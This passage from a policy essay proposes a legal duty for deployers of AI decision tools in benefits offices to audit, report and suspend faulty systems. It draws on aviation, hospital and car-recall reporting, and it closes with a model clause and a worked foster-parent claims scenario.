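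Someone at the provider has to be responsible for meeting the duty. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models: risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A self-correction duty could require providers to name a person for each, and bar anyone whose bonus depends on sales from deciding whether to withdraw a model.

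Outsiders will find some faults first, but many AI companies' terms discourage them from testing models. Researchers have therefore proposed protecting good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans, according to Stanford HAI.

### Rewarding those who look least

A company that checks few outputs will find few errors, so a duty that depends on known errors could penalise careful companies more than careless ones. Hospitals show how much an organisation can miss. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that hospitals' own systems had missed half of the events that harmed hospitalised Medicare patients, often because staff applied a narrow definition of harm. TechTarget puts the share missed at 49% for October 2018, compared with 86% in a 2012 report.

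Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 patient harm events they had recorded, and they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. The sample is small, but a legal duty was evidently not enough to get most of the 15 events reported.

A compulsory random audit removes most of the advantage of not looking for errors, since every deployer has to check the same share of its tool's decisions. Skipping the audit should itself be a breach, even if the tool later proves excellent.

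Audits miss rare errors, so the duty also depends on people speaking up. Aviation has the longest experience of protecting people who do. According to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Connell, 2017), six weeks before a fatal TWA crash in 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control in the same way as the TWA crew and narrowly missed the mountain that the TWA plane later hit. AOPA says United reported the incident, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it did not know what to do with the information.

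Pilots now send such reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. The number rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and AOPA gives 94,302 for 2017. Filing a report can protect a pilot who breaks a rule from a penalty, but only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, according to Boldmethod. The pilot must also have filed the report within ten days and not have used this protection in the past five years.

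Denmark went further in 2001 by making reports compulsory and confidential, and by protecting the people who filed them from punishment. Flight safety reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). All three changes came at once, so their separate effects are unknown. The increase does not mean that flying became more dangerous. The FAA acknowledges that even its protected system receives reports of only some events.

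Honda's case shows what can happen when a carmaker has to report on itself and nobody checks. Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury between 2003 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2015). It paid the legal maximum of $35 million, or about $20,000 per claim, and another $35 million for failing to report warranty claims. It also had to train its staff, write procedures and undergo two outside audits. NHTSA closed the case once Honda had met these obligations, without judging how well it had done so (*Honda EWR Reporting*, 2016).

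The law should therefore protect honest reports and punish concealment. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites an argument for separating AI incident reports from liability, as aviation does, and for independent investigators. Companies may also stay silent to protect trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests borrowing from the EU's aviation rules, which remove identifying details from reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests a further compromise, making reports compulsory for developers and voluntary for users.

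Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements could burden companies, produce little useful information and expose them to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that a company with a record of reporting and learning from incidents could more easily prove in court that it had acted reasonably. Both have a point, and limiting the duty to listed uses would address some of Thierer's concern. But any legal protection for those who report should cover only the act of reporting. A claimant must still be able to appeal or sue over a wrong refusal, and the office must still be able to suspend the tool based on a report.

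### Narrow definitions and new version numbers

A provider might call a wrong refusal a "difference of interpretation", or release version 4.2 and claim that version 4.1's errors no longer count. The duty can address the first tactic by defining errors before the tool goes into use, based on what happens to the claimant. Giving someone the wrong amount would then be an error whatever the cause, and the provider could dispute the facts of a case but not the definition.

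The record of errors should be tied to what the system is used for, so that it carries over to new versions. This is hard on a provider that really has rebuilt its product, but the provider can clear the record if the rebuilt product passes the same test as any other repair.

### When stopping does more harm than running

Suspending an AI system can lead to worse mistakes than the system made, or leave people without any decision. Coglianese and Crum would compare an AI system's errors with those of the existing human-run system, and Waymo makes a similar argument about human drivers.

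This is a good reason to suspend as little as possible and to keep a working fallback, but a weaker reason to have no duty to suspend. A deployer that wants to keep a failing tool running should have to show the fallback's error rate, explain what extra checks it will make in the meantime, and set a date for building a better fallback. Otherwise an office could make its tool impossible to suspend by dismissing the staff who know how to do the work.

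### What small organisations can afford

Exempting small deployers would be simple, but a wrong refusal harms their claimants as much as it harms those of larger deployers. Letting small deployers buy a cheaper audit could be worse than exempting them, because cheap audits in Gujarat gave false reassurance.

Suppose a small office decides 500 claims a week and checks 25 of them, or 5%. With the CUSUM chart described earlier, it would need about 94 weeks to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%. By then it would have made about 940 wrong decisions, as many as the large office makes in under five weeks. The number of people a fault affects before it is detected therefore depends on the share of decisions checked rather than the size of the office, though detection takes longer in a smaller office.

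Twenty such offices using the same version of the tool could pool their checks, for a total of 500 a week. They would then detect a general decline as quickly as the large office, and pooling would cost little more than sharing a spreadsheet. It would not reveal a fault that affects only one town's claims. A fund that charges providers in proportion to their revenue could pay for outside verification of repairs.

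### The person who takes the blame

Htin calls the human overseer of an AI system a potential "liability sponge". After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Caseworkers who use AI for housing benefits face similar blame, either for ignoring the data if they override the tool and something terrible happens, or for discrimination if they follow the tool and it discriminates.

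A self-correction duty could make this worse if an office could meet it by appointing one overworked employee to "monitor" 10,000 decisions. The duty should therefore fall on the organisation, and human review should count as a safeguard only if it works. Htin recommends training reviewers on how the system fails. The office could also test reviewers by adding some decisions it knows to be wrong to their files. If the reviewers miss most of these errors, the office needs a different safeguard, and disciplining the reviewers would not provide one.

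### A model clause

This clause is an illustration. Its numbers suit the benefits office and would need to change for other systems.

1. Before using the system, the deployer must record the types of case it will decide, what counts as an error, the suspension threshold and the fallback.
2. Each week, the deployer must check 5% of decisions, chosen at random. Checkers must decide each case before they see the system's answer.
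3. If two checked decisions of one type are wrong in the same week, or complaints suggest a recurring error, the deployer must check 20 more of that type on the next working day.
4. If two or more of those 20 are wrong, the deployer must stop the system from deciding that type of case within one working day. It must stop the whole system if the overall error rate crosses the suspension threshold, and may do so after one severe error.
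5. The provider must warn other deployers of the same version within two working days and explain the cause within ten.
6. The deployer must find and correct earlier decisions that the error affected.
7. The system may decide those cases again once a verifier assigned by the regulator finds no more than three errors in 150 fresh cases and no serious side effects.
8. The provider may appeal within five working days, and a reviewer must decide within ten. The suspension continues meanwhile, unless the reviewer finds that the fallback does more harm.
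9. A new name or version does not erase the record of errors.
10. Nobody may penalise a person for reporting an error or stopping the system in good faith. Failing to make the required checks is a breach, whatever the error rate.

### The week that foster parents' claims start to fail

Suppose the provider installs an update on a Sunday night, and from Monday the tool gets every foster parent's claim wrong. It decides about 20 of these a day. Staff check 100 decisions a day, about one of which is on a foster parent's claim. That gives them a 60% chance of finding two such errors by Tuesday evening, 80% by Wednesday and 96% by Friday.

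Suppose they find the second one on Tuesday. On Wednesday they check 20 more foster parents' claims and find that all 20 were decided wrongly. On Thursday morning the office stops the tool from deciding foster parents' claims. By then about 60 foster parents have received wrong decisions, which staff must correct. Staff also take over the 100 claims that foster parents make each week, which is a twentieth of what staff can handle. The tool continues to decide the other 99% of claims.

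Without the third and fourth paragraphs, the office would have had only its overall limit. The tool's error rate is now 1.99%, just within that limit, and the CUSUM chart would take almost five weeks to raise an alarm. By then, about 470 foster parents would have received wrong decisions.

The provider's quickest remedy is to roll back to the old version. The verifier can test that version on the claims staff have decided since Monday, which are all fresh because they arrived after the provider built it. Staff will have decided 150 of these claims by the middle of the following week, so the tool could be deciding foster parents' claims again about ten days after the fault appeared. If the provider repairs the new version instead, the test will take longer because it cannot include any claims the provider studied for the repair.

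A tool with a 1% error rate would pass the verifier's test about 94% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate would pass only about 5% of the time. The test cannot reliably distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% one, so the office should check extra claims from foster parents for some weeks after the test.

False alarms should be rare. If the office had 100 claim types of equal size and the tool worked normally, chance would cause one unnecessary second check about every eight weeks, and fewer than 2% of those checks would lead to a suspension.

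The clause would catch a milder fault more slowly. If the tool got 20% of foster parents' claims wrong, only about a quarter of weekly audits would include two of the errors. The office would wait almost four weeks on average, and about 75 foster parents would receive wrong decisions in that time. Complaints could bring the second check forward if the tool was refusing people, but if it was overpaying them, the office would probably have to wait for the audit.
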